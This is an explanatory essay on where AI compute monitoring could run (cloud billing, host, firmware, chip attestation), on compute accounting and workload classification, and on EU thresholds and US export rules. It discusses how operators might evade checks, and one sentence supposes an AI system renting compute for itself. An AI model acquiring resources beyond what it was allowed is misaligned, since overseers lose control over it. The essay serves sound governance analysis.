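# Where AI compute monitoring should run, and how much privilege and privacy it should demand

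## What compute monitoring is and where it can run

Compute monitoring means gathering evidence about the processing power, or compute, used to train and run AI models. The evidence may concern where the chips are, who uses them, or how much they calculate, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of numerical work. Governments took an interest because compute is easier to regulate than the other ingredients of AI. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives the usual reasons: big training runs need buildings and a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect them; sellers can refuse to supply advanced chips; and regulators can write rules based on FLOP counts. The EU's AI Act, for example, puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Developers supply their own FLOP counts, however, and Ansari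 found that the EU, the US and the UK all lacked an independent technical means of checking them.

Governments, treaty partners and chipmakers might want such a check to learn different things. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department announced a rule requiring data centres and chip exporters to find out who owns or controls their customers (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Partners to a future treaty would care more about how much compute is used than about who uses it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes "compute accounting", in which a verifier estimates all the AI compute a country or company has used and compares it with the uses that party has declared. A large unexplained remainder could hide a secret training run. Chipmakers have commercial reasons to check how their chips are used. Some of Nvidia's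 customers have wired gaming chips together for AI training in breach of its terms of service, according to O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*.

Each of these parties has to choose a monitoring point, the place where the evidence comes from. It could be a cloud provider's records, software on the server, the chip itself, or a separate device or human inspector. US law may soon require a check without specifying the monitoring point. The Chip Security Act, a bill against chip smuggling that passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee in March 2026, would let the Commerce Department choose any "software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled security mechanism or a physical security mechanism" (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*).

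People close to the bill disagree about whether the more technical options would work. The chip industry's trade association called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could track its chips. Nvidia did not comment. The bill could be included in the annual defence package. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that on 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed a slate of chip-export measures for that package.

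### The layers of a data centre

The outermost layer where monitoring can run is the cloud provider, the company that rents out computing capacity. To bill customers, it already records which chips they rented, for how many hours, how the chips were networked, and how much power and bandwidth they used. It also knows who pays. But it can't monitor other companies' chips, including those of a firm that trains on its own servers.

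Monitoring can also run on the server. An accelerator (a chip, usually a GPU, specialised for AI calculations) needs a host, which is a server with its own processor and operating system. On rented machines, a program called a hypervisor usually divides the host into virtual machines. The customer runs an operating system inside one of these, while the provider runs the hypervisor and everything under it. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) explains that in a GPU's ordinary mode, the host's administrators can read and change the GPU's memory and control settings. Software on the host can therefore potentially see the customer's data and the model itself, which is far more than anyone needs to count chip-hours.

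Firmware is low-level software that sits beneath the operating system and is stored on the devices themselves. A server has boot firmware, which starts the machine, and usually also firmware on a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets staff manage the server even when its main operating system is down. Manufacturers write most of this code, but the operator decides when to install updates, so the two share control of it.

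The accelerator, the innermost layer, is itself a computer. Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University describe three small processors inside Nvidia's H100 that handle start-up, control and security. Nvidia signs their firmware and the chip checks the signature before running it, so Nvidia still controls the chip's lowest-level code after another company buys the GPU. The H100 also has counters for operations and memory traffic. Nvidia built these for debugging, but they could also supply data for compute metering (counting the calculations a chip performs). The chip does not record the customer's name or what the job is for.

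"In the chip" is a loose phrase. O'Gara and colleagues count network cards and switches among the relevant hardware, and they point out that some hardware-enabled mechanisms need only a firmware or driver update that uses security features the chips already have. A proposal for chip-level monitoring could therefore require either a software release or a new generation of chips.

### Privilege, and what depth costs

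Privilege is how much of a machine a program can read or change. An ordinary program has little privilege. The processor confines it to its own memory, and it must request files, network connections and devices from the operating system. The kernel, the core of the operating system, handles those requests and can read or change almost everything on the machine. The hypervisor and the firmware run below the kernel and can interfere with it. Firmware also stays in place when someone wipes the disk and installs a new operating system.

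Each layer gets its information about the machine from the layers below. A monitoring program that queries the kernel for a list of running jobs receives whatever the kernel returns, and anyone who controls the kernel can edit that list. A monitor can therefore resist tampering only by people who control none of the layers below it.

How deep in the system monitoring has to run depends on who might be cheating. A cloud provider checking on its customers already controls the layers beneath them, so fairly ordinary software on the host is enough. A government that distrusts the provider gains much less from the same software, because the provider can change it. The government needs evidence from somewhere the provider cannot change, such as the chip's signed firmware, or it needs to send an inspector.

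Running monitoring code deeper in the system carries more risk. A bug in an ordinary program usually crashes only that program, but a bug in the kernel can crash the whole machine or give an intruder control of it, and a firmware compromise can survive the usual clean-up. Deep code is also hard for outsiders to examine. Most of the system that protects data on Nvidia's H100 is closed, so Gu and colleagues had to piece together how it works from open-source driver code, intercepted messages and patents. A conference talk credited one of the chip's processors with producing security reports, while Nvidia's patents credited another, and the researchers could not settle the exact details. They also scanned the GPU's control registers, the small stores that hold its settings, from the host. Turning on the protected mode cut the share returning readable values from 7.94% to 0.02%, but 1,042 entries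 remained readable, and no public documentation explains what each of them does. A data-centre operator ordered to accept monitoring firmware would probably understand it no better than these researchers understood Nvidia's system.

So code that runs deeper in the system is harder for the machine's owner to deceive, has access to more information, and does more harm when it fails. Most of the argument over where to run compute monitoring concerns this trade-off.

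Code with more privilege doesn't always intrude more on privacy, because it may send out much less than it could see. One proposed location check uses a secret key inside the chip but sends little beyond a signed reply, whose travel time limits how far away the chip can be. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates this check as highly effective and "not invasive", and on-site inspection as equally effective but invasive. The invasiveness rating covers the access a verifier needs, but not what the firmware behind the check could do if an attacker took it over, which may be the bigger worry for a data-centre firm.

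### Trusted execution environments

Normally, whoever controls a lower layer can read everything above it. Chipmakers designed trusted execution environments as an exception. The hardware encrypts a virtual machine's memory with keys that the hypervisor and the host's operating system never hold, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes. Intel's version covers the server's main processor, and Nvidia's extends the protected area onto the GPU and encrypts the link between the two.

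In April 2026, Ansari judged the H100 version of these environments fit only for bounded checks on a single GPU, because it did not yet support jobs spread over several. A frontier training run uses hundreds or thousands. The Blackwell benchmark, from August, describes a system that also encrypts the links between GPUs. This partly answers Ansari's objection, but protecting one multi-GPU system is still a smaller task than verifying a whole training cluster.

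The technology can both hinder and help monitoring. It prevents the provider from seeing its customer's work, so a monitor on the host that relies on reading that work is no longer useful, and the provider has only outside signals such as power draw and hours. But a monitor running inside the protected area could produce evidence that the operator cannot alter. A developer might use this evidence to prove to a regulator that a training run stayed under a threshold, without handing over the model or the data. Ansari thinks this use still needs research and development before it is fit for governance.

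The protection also has limits that matter more in compute monitoring than in its original market. Gu and colleagues note that the design doesn't guarantee availability, so whoever controls the host can shut the system down at will. It also doesn't cover sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's packaging to probe the inside. A customer renting a GPU from a reputable cloud can accept both limits. In compute monitoring, however, the suspect may be the owner, who has physical access to the machine and as much time as an attack takes. Even an owner who can't forge a report can always stop reporting, so any rule built on this technology has to specify what happens when the reports stop.

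### Remote attestation, step by step

A distant party still needs some reason to believe that the right software is running. Remote attestation provides one by having the machine send a signed report of its hardware and software. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, written by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues for the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, sets out the general scheme. The H100 follows much the same pattern.

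1. The manufacturer gives the device a secret. On the H100, Nvidia burns a unique key into fuses during manufacture, and only a security processor on the chip can use it. This is the root of trust, the component on which every later check rests. Someone has to vouch for it, because the device produces no evidence about it.
2. When the machine starts, each piece of software measures the next before running it. Measuring means computing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code. In the example Birkholz and colleagues give, code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, the small program that loads the operating system, and the bootloader then measures the kernel. The design must prevent the bootloader from rewriting its own fingerprint.
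3. The verifier sends a nonce, an unpredictable number it has just made up. Without this fresh challenge, a dishonest operator could save a good report and send it again later.
4. The device signs its fingerprints together with the nonce. The H100's report has room for 64 of these measurements. The chip derives its signing key by mixing the fused secret with measurements of its firmware, so different firmware would give a different key.
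5. The verifier checks the signature, traces the certificates behind the key back to the manufacturer, asks whether anyone has revoked them, and compares the fingerprints with a list of approved values. Its verdict goes to whoever has to act on it, for instance a bank deciding whether to deal with the machine.

For an Nvidia GPU, Nvidia certifies the key, runs the revocation service and publishes the approved values. A verifier can do the calculations itself, but it relies on Nvidia for all three.

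A valid report proves only that a device holding a genuine key started with software that matches the list, and that it signed the report after the challenge arrived. The match identifies the software but doesn't show that it is benign, and an approved version with an undiscovered flaw will still pass. The machine's state can also change immediately after it signs. Birkholz and colleagues add that the values in the report may have been recorded long before the signature, as start-up measurements normally are.

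The attestation report also doesn't show which country the chip is in, who sends it work, or whether there are a thousand undeclared chips in the next room. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro over an alleged scheme to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the scheme allegedly involved showing inspectors non-working replica servers with serial-number stickers on them. A replica could not have answered a cryptographic challenge, and they suggest attestation of a powered-on chip as stronger confirmation. But the real chips could have answered the challenge from China, and the verifier would not have known without some way to tell where the answer came from.

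### Four tests for any monitoring point

With the layers and their weaknesses in view, four questions do most of the work in judging a proposal.

- Whom must one trust? There is always someone. With billing records it is the provider, and with attestation it is the chip's manufacturer. Trust that suits one party may be worthless to another: a US regulator may be content with keys that Nvidia certifies, while a rival state in a treaty with the US has good reason not to be.
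- How can someone evade the check, and at what cost? Ansari separates companies that want to dodge licensing costs, well-funded groups outside government, and states with laboratories that can take chips apart. No design has to stop all of them to be worth having. Ansari's standard is that cheating should cost companies and non-state groups more than compliance would, and that a state's tampering should leave traces an inspector can find. Avellar and Grunewald take a similar line, that a check earns its place if it makes evasion more expensive.
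- Which lawful users does it shut out? Birkholz and colleagues note that an operator can restrict or withdraw a system that fails attestation or cannot perform it. A university laboratory that compiled its own kernel would then look much like a cheat, since in neither case does the fingerprint appear on the list. This is collateral exclusion, and it grows as the list of approved systems gets shorter.
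- What new security risk does it create? The monitor is more code for attackers to aim at, possibly in a very privileged place. Its reports are sensitive too. An attacker who learns that a machine runs a weak version of its firmware knows where to strike.

These questions involve trade-offs. Moving the check from the host into the chip makes it harder to evade, but usually leads to a worse answer to the last question.

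### Why look at games, music CDs and phones

Data-centre monitoring has little history, but companies have been putting checks on other people's machines for decades. Sony's music business sold CDs that installed hidden copy-protection software, game publishers run anticheat programs in the kernels of players' PCs, and app makers use attestation to decide which phones to serve. In all three cases, the check runs on hardware whose owner has a reason to defeat it, as it would under a chip-monitoring rule. Birkholz and colleagues give the phone as an example of a device whose user must not be able to extract the signing keys. These systems have also run at a far larger scale than any AI monitoring scheme, and their failures are publicly documented.

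The comparison is weakest on who owns the machines. Consumers, who own the home PCs, mostly click through the terms, can't negotiate them, and have no engineers to examine what they have installed. Data-centre firms have lawyers and security staff, and can demand an audit or a change to the contract. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023. These chips also sit in known types of building, so inspectors could visit to back up a software check, which no game publisher could do across millions of homes. The consumer record probably overstates how many lawful users a data-centre check would lock out by accident, since server fleets are more uniform than home PCs. It almost certainly understates the opposition, because a state that wants forbidden chips can pay for a laboratory, while a game cheat has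 a hobbyist's budget.

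## Choosing what to verify and the least data that shows it

How much data a monitor needs depends on the claim it checks. A regulator checking whether a shipment of chips is still in Malaysia has no reason to read anyone's code. Avellar and Grunewald divide checks into those on where chips are, who uses them and what the chips do. The last group needs dividing again, because counting a customer's calculations takes far less data than finding out what the calculations were for.

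| Claim | Least revealing data that could settle it | What the data exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Where a chip is | Invoices, shipping papers and serial numbers, or a timed reply from the chip | Suppliers' dealings; the sites of data centres |
| Who is using it | Ownership records and identity documents | The customer's owners and business links |
| How much compute a job consumed | Type and number of chips, hours billed, average utilisation | The size and timing of the customer's projects |
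| Whether the job is training | Power and network totals, or proof that the network is too slow for training | The pattern of the developer's work |
| Whether a job used a particular model or followed a particular rule | Samples of memory contents, code, training data or the model itself | The developer's core secrets, customers' data and any state secrets among them |

Paperwork is the easiest evidence of a chip's location to collect. An auditor can take a random sample of chips and trace each one from the invoice to the receiving warehouse's log. Avellar and Grunewald expect this to work only against cheats of low to moderate sophistication, since documents are easy to forge. A timed reply from the chip (a ping-based location check) is harder to fake but works only once the chip is installed and connected to a network. Avellar and Grunewald also propose a check that needs almost no data,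 in which officials would pick a serial number at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship that chip to a nearby US embassy or consulate. Operators already swap out failed chips (about 0.45% a year in one fleet of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs), so the extra burden should be small.

Establishing who uses a chip takes names and very little technical data. This is the know-your-customer check that banks use, and much of it draws on public company filings. The results go out of date, though, so an exporter that clears a buyer in March may not know who is using the chips in June.

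It is harder to tell from outside whether a job is training, because training and other AI work consist of the same basic arithmetic (Scher and Thiergart, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 2024). Inferring the type of job from power draw and network traffic, called workload classification, may work on a cooperative operator. But a state that wanted to disguise its training could probably accept a slowdown of 20% or so to do it.

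Scher and Thiergart see more promise in limiting network bandwidth. An operator would divide its chips into pods of, say, 128, with fast links inside each pod and slow links between pods. The slow links could carry the text that a finished model reads and writes, but not the much larger updates that chips exchange during a big training run. Inspectors could check the cabling and install cameras without seeing the code. But lawful work with images or video might also exceed the slow links' capacity, and better methods of training over slow connections would weaken the check.

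Some rules concern the model itself. A treaty might require developers to test every frontier model for weapons-related abilities before wide release, or to keep certain biological data out of training. Power readings can't show whether a developer has followed either rule, so the verifier needs the code, the training data or the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), or a trustworthy summary of them.

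Verification may not need data from every chip. In an example from *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), chips save a snapshot of the weights about once every ten days, and inspectors examine a random sample of chips. A big run leaves traces on many chips, so a small sample can catch it. If a forbidden run occupied one chip in ten and each of those held a snapshot, checking 22 chips at random would give about a 90% chance of finding a snapshot from it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a more elaborate option, where a secure processor attaches a "receipt" to each intermediate result, recording how much computation went into it. Adding up the receipts gives the total for the finished weights. The receipts could also carry fingerprints of the training data, letting a developer later prove to an auditor which data it had used.

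### Whose secrets are at stake

Invoices and ownership records mostly reveal commercial dealings. A list of data-centre sites is more sensitive because an enemy could use it to choose targets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats that risk as tolerable because the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

Chip-hours and power totals could tell a rival roughly how big a developer's next model will be and when to expect it. That information has some value, but a rival couldn't use it to copy the model, as it could with the code and weights. Scher and Thiergart expect code and weights to rank among the most sensitive information a state holds if governments come to run the leading AI projects.

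Re-running past jobs to verify them poses the greatest privacy risk to customers, because the operator has to store what they typed in. This could include medical records or classified intelligence, and some AI companies now let customers choose to have nothing kept. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests storing the data for only a few days, in the customer's own country, or storing only a random sample. It estimates that storage adds only around 0.01% or less to the cost of running the model.

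*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) suggests limiting the regulator's powers by sharing data only when an owner volunteers to prove something, with no remote monitoring or control. That suits developers who want to show compliance, but it provides no data on those who don't volunteer.

### What chip-hours can show

Take a training run of 10^25 FLOP, the figure in the EU's AI Act, on chips that each deliver about 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second. This assumes 40% utilisation (the share of peak speed that a job achieves) on an Nvidia H100, which peaks at about 10^15 FLOP per second.

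- 10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds
- 2.5 × 10^10 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 6.9 million chip-hours
- 6.9 million ÷ 10,000 chips ≈ 694 hours, or 29 days

A cloud provider's billing records and the chip's specifications supply everything in this calculation except the utilisation. Avellar and Grunewald propose that the provider measure utilisation where it can, and otherwise assume a default or infer it from power use. The choice matters because *Verifying International Agreements on AI* puts utilisation anywhere from under 1% to about 90%, depending on the job, hardware and software. At 90%, the same run takes only 3.1 million chip-hours.

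Billing records are therefore better at ruling out a training run than at proving that one happened. Even if H100s ran nonstop at their peak 16-bit speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second, a 10^25 FLOP run would take 2.8 million H100-hours. A customer who rented fewer hours cannot have done the run on those chips in 16-bit arithmetic, and a regulator can establish this without reading the customer's code. The chips handle 8-bit numbers about twice as fast, so a careful regulator would halve the cut-off. Renting 7 million hours would be enough for the run, but the customer could just as well have used them to serve a chatbot.

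The records don't include the job's purpose. Avellar and Grunewald suggest comparing a customer's usage with its line of business, so that very heavy use by a biology laboratory would be flagged. They accept that a well-chosen front company would defeat this check, and that some of the most worrying uses, such as weapons development, may need too little compute to stand out.

A customer can also stay under the 2.8 million hour cut-off by splitting its work among providers. Renting 1.5 million hours from each of five providers, for example, gives it 7.5 million hours in all. Avellar and Grunewald think providers would need to share information, as banks do to catch fraud. That would close much of the gap, but it would also tell more companies about each customer's business.

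Developers can also spend compute after the main training run, by training the finished model further or letting it calculate for longer before each answer. Those chip-hours do appear on an invoice, but possibly months later and at another company, with nothing to link them to the original run.

### Compute accounting

Compute accounting compares an operator's total compute with its declared uses, so the verifier doesn't have to identify a forbidden run. The operator only has to account for enough chip-hours that too few are left for a forbidden run.

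Suppose a treaty bans runs above 10^25 FLOP, and a data centre has 10,000 H100s. Over 90 days it has 21.6 million chip-hours available. A hidden run at peak speed would need 2.8 million of them to reach the limit, so the operator has to explain about 87% of its chip-hours. If the verifier assumes that nobody exceeds 40% utilisation, the operator could leave up to 32% unexplained. The allowance for unexplained chip-hours has to cover all of an operator's sites together, for as long as a hidden run might last. Otherwise, unexplained chip-hours at several data centres could add up to a violation.

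Chip-hours are fairly easy to total, but explaining how they were used exposes secrets. One way to confirm a declared job is to re-run random pieces of it on computers that both sides trust, which requires the code. Network limits avoid this problem because the operator only has to show that a pod could not have taken part in a large run.

It is also hard to tell from a declared job exactly how much chip time it needed. During training, chips often recalculate intermediate results to save memory. Scher and Thiergart give the example of an operator that declares a run of 10^25 FLOP when its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. A cheat could try to hide work in a gap like that. One remedy in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* is to credit each declared job with only the hours an efficient operator would have needed.

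This can make an honest but inefficient operator look guilty. If the verifier assumes 50% utilisation, a declared run of 10^25 FLOP accounts for 5.6 million chip-hours. An operator that managed only 40% used 6.9 million, so about 1.4 million hours look suspicious. The paper proposes using realistic estimates of efficiency and helping operators to reach them, perhaps with compensation. The verifier can also estimate the total from power meters, but the energy per calculation varies with the type of work, the chip's clock speed and the cooling. The weather also has an effect, and Meta found that its training speed for Llama 3 varied by 1–2% with the time of day.

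### Compute thresholds in law

The amendments to the AI Act that took effect in July 2026 kept the EU's threshold. In the version on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose model is still presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and so to pose systemic risk, if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and the provider of a model above it can argue that the model exceptionally poses none, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains.

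A provider has two weeks to notify the Commission once a model meets the threshold or is expected to, and it supplies its own estimate and method, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* adds that the compute count includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. Providers can estimate it by tracking their GPU usage or by calculating the number of training operations from the model's architecture.

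Companies that modify a model depend on the same compute figures. AFME, a trade association for European financial markets, told the Commission that providers are not always willing to disclose their compute, which leaves these companies relying on the provider's word.

The Commission now has more power to challenge these reports. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when those powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A team that small could check a provider's hardware-based estimate with little effort by comparing it with the provider's cloud invoices, at least where the provider rents its chips.

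The United States also briefly had a different kind of threshold. Ansari describes a 2023 executive order that made cloud providers report clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second (about 100,000 H100s at peak speed) if their networking was also fast enough. A later order revoked it in January 2025. Such a rule requires only a list of installed equipment, not a record of what customers did.

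Critics object that compute is becoming a less reliable sign of what a model can do. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, warns that FLOP thresholds "may quickly become a poor proxy for risk". Developers keep using more compute, so a fixed threshold catches more and more ordinary models. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that tens of models would probably pass the EU's threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it despite pressure from experts and governments. Better algorithms also allow developers to build equally capable models with less compute, so a dangerous model could stay below the threshold. Raising the threshold to 10^26, a proposal Ansari cites, would exempt the ordinary models but miss more of the dangerous ones.

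The Commission accepts part of this. It calls training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but the most appropriate measure for now, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. One advantage of using compute is that developers allocate chips before they train. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, propose that developers notify regulators at that point, before there is a finished model to test. They also recommend reviewing the threshold regularly, and Article 51 already obliges the Commission to amend it when necessary to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* acknowledges that no fixed limit can hold back a given ability forever. It proposes using verification to monitor the most advanced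 models, so that governments can prepare defences before the same abilities spread.

This is a good defence of a threshold that triggers a closer look. It is a much weaker defence of a treaty that bans training runs above a certain size, because a state that learns to train more efficiently could obey the limit and still build what its partners wanted to prevent.

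## Monitoring by cloud providers

A regulator who doubts a developer's compute figures can ask the company that rented it the chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines what these companies already know about their customers, drawing on the privacy policies of large and small providers and interviews with six of them. Providers may hold identity documents, tax numbers, and login locations and time zones, as well as names and payment details. They also record a good deal about the computing work their customers run.

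| Data | Do providers already collect it? | Can a customer distort it? |
|---|---|---|
| Names, addresses, payment details, login locations | Yes | Yes, much of it |
| Chips rented, their configuration and the hours used | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all |
| Power draw and traffic between servers | Yes, for maintenance | By changing the job, probably at some cost in speed |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some do | By changing the job, probably at some cost in speed |
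| Code, training data and settings | No | Providers can't normally inspect it |

Of the information cloud providers hold about a customer, identity is the easiest to fake and billing records are the hardest. A customer can give a false address, but it can't use 10,000 chips for a month and be billed for only 100. This helps regulators, because billing records contain most of what they need to estimate how much compute a job used.

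### The case for using providers

Governments already require some private companies to check on their customers. Airlines have to verify passengers' identities and turn some of them away, and banks have to keep records and look for money laundering. Heim and colleagues propose that compute providers similarly secure the models on their machines, keep records, verify what customers tell regulators, and cut off customers who break the rules. Cutting off a customer is technically simple, since a provider controls its own hardware and already suspends accounts. Blocking a particular model is much harder, because the provider would have to look at the customer's code and data to find it.

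The slightly older *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) argued for identity checks through know-your-customer (KYC) rules. At the time, US cloud companies had no duty to verify who was renting their advanced chips, and a Chinese firm that could not buy those chips could still use them remotely.

Egan and Heim thought that renting out compute gave the US government more control than selling chips. Nobody can recall a chip after export, and a buyer can accumulate a large amount of compute through many small purchases. A cloud provider can cut off a customer's access and see how much compute each customer is using. A government could therefore let a Chinese company rent modest amounts of compute, but not enough for a frontier model. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on Chinese customers because they expected it to reduce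 American cloud providers' market share while China built its own capacity or rented elsewhere.

Under their scheme, the government would set a threshold in total operations and revise it as training became more efficient. Providers would convert each customer's chip-hours into operations, and Ansari describes how they could set warnings at fixed fractions of the threshold. Providers would verify the identity of customers approaching the threshold, keep records, and report anyone who matched a high-risk profile supplied by the government. Companies on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, could not exceed the threshold. Egan and Heim add that verifying every customer as a real legal entity would also obstruct an AI system trying to rent computing power for itself.

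They also say that the scheme needs no sacrifice of privacy, because providers already have the usage data. But a duty to report reduces privacy even if nobody collects anything new, because a company that gives its cloud provider a passport scan and a billing history has not agreed to let the government read them. Heim and colleagues are more careful, and suggest that regulators could get high-level usage figures on request while providers keep the detailed records unless an investigation or a court case requires them. They also concede that very detailed metadata, such as readings from individual chips, might reveal something about the customer's data.

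Still, there is a good privacy case for monitoring metadata rather than content, since a bill contains neither the model's weights nor anything its users typed. The check also needs no new privileged software.

### Telling one job from another

Metadata shows how much compute a customer used more clearly than what they used it for, which workload classification tries to infer. Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run in 2024 to be recognisable because it would keep tens of thousands of accelerators busy at a fairly constant rate. Its servers would exchange data in regular patterns, with little traffic between the cluster and the internet during training. A chatbot's servers, by contrast, constantly exchange data with the internet.

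A provider could turn these features into simple rules or train a machine-learning classifier on examples. The most often quoted accuracy for such classifiers is 95%, from work on the MIT Supercloud Dataset, which contains chip-level readings from more than 3,000 jobs. Researchers trained classifiers on this data to distinguish AI workloads across ten model architectures. Other groups have achieved similar accuracy on other kinds of high-performance computing, some using only power readings.

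The 95% figure can't be assumed to hold on a commercial cloud. Heim and colleagues point out that the researchers ran most of the labelled jobs themselves, so the software and data were probably more uniform than real customers' would be. The researchers also used few types and sizes of machine. Distinguishing workloads across ten known architectures also differs somewhat from deciding whether an unfamiliar job is a reportable training run.

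Even a classifier that really was 95% accurate would raise mostly false alarms if the jobs it was meant to detect were rare. As a hypothetical example, suppose a provider runs 100,000 jobs, 1 in 1,000 of them is of interest to the regulator, and the classifier is right 95% of the time on both these jobs and the others.

- It flags 95 of the 100 jobs of interest and misses 5.
- It wrongly flags 5% of the other 99,900 jobs, or 4,995.
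- It raises 5,090 alarms in all, of which 95 are true. That is about 2%.

A provider that sent all of these to a regulator would report about 50 innocent jobs for each one that mattered. Heim and colleagues share this concern and say a 5% error rate may be far too high when the result is a report to the government.

They propose using the classifier late in the process. The provider first lists the few hardware configurations on which anyone could train a frontier model efficiently, and ignores everything else. It then verifies the identity of each customer who wants one of these configurations and asks about the intended use. The classifier only checks whether the declared use fits the readings, and staff follow up where the result is uncertain. To continue the illustration, suppose the size filter leaves 1,000 jobs, including all 100 jobs of interest. The same classifier now raises 95 true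 alarms and 45 false ones, so about two in three are true. The 45 mistaken inquiries would be a nuisance, but a provider could handle them by phone.

None of this accounts for customers who try to fool the classifier, much as criminals split large payments to avoid automatic bank reports. Ansari found no systematic test of workload classifiers' accuracy under deliberate evasion, and no published false-positive rate for detecting training from power use alone. Accuracy also falls when a customer spreads training over several providers. For now, classification is a reasonable way to decide which customers to question, but it is poor evidence for an accusation, and a clean result is little reassurance about a customer with the skill and motive to hide.

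### From executive order to export rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, advised in January 2009 that its rules did not cover selling computing capacity through the cloud, and repeated this in 2014. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that, until November 2026, US controls did not bar data centres from giving remote access to customers in countries where exporting the same chips would have needed a licence.

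Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, was the first attempt to give providers a monitoring role. Besides requiring reports on very large clusters, it required US providers to run what was in effect a KYC programme for foreign customers, and to tell the government when one of them trained a highly capable model. The Commerce Department proposed detailed identity rules in early 2024. Heim and colleagues welcomed the order but thought it left a gap, because a domestic customer could just as well train a dangerous model. They wanted providers to also record and validate domestic customers who reached frontier scale.

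President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari thinks it at least showed that reporting by cloud providers is workable. That conclusion seems too strong for an order that lasted fifteen months, and Ansari accepts that nobody tested how accurate the reports would be if people tried to cheat.

In the same month, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The chip industry's trade association, SIA (2025), objected that it would burden a vast range of mainstream products "regardless of use case or cluster size". The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but identity checks survived in a less visible form. According to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), the new administration wrote many of the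 same KYC requirements into individual deals and licences. For example, BIS made KYC checks one of its conditions for approving certain chip exports to China.

The general rule came back in November 2026, when BIS published *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It took effect on 19 November as an interim final rule, so it already binds companies while the public can comment on it until 19 January 2027. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations says this was a first for a BIS rule.

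The new control still applies to chips. A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they are going to a data centre that will provide a "significant" volume of compute to certain customers. Those customers are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The embargo list has more than 20 countries, including China, Iran and North Korea. BIS will decide applications case by case.

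The duty continues after the chips arrive. If a data centre later begins to supply significant compute to such customers, its owner or operator may need a licence, even if it had no part in the original export. Data centres that were already doing so before the rule came out have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that "significant" means more than 12 million units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP), at one data centre or across several that operate as a linked whole. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it is working on. An Nvidia H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 16,000 and the threshold is roughly 750 H100s. At 40% utilisation, they would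 need just over a year to reach the EU's 10^25 FLOP. By comparison, the 2023 order set its reporting threshold for clusters at about 100,000 H100s.

BIS expects operators to find out whether anyone in the listed countries owns or controls their customers, even through other companies. Operators also have to know how much compute each of these customers can use. Most of this is the KYC and record keeping that Egan and Heim had in mind. But the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which pick products for online shoppers or posts for social media users. An operator that relies on this exemption has to know what its customer's chips are doing, which again raises the problem of telling one job from another. Most operators probably can't get better evidence than a signed declaration from the customer.

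The rule's other main part requires exporters to get a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk that chips will end up somewhere else. Chips for companies based in the US, or with an ultimate parent there, are exempt if the monthly reports are filed. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter licensing.

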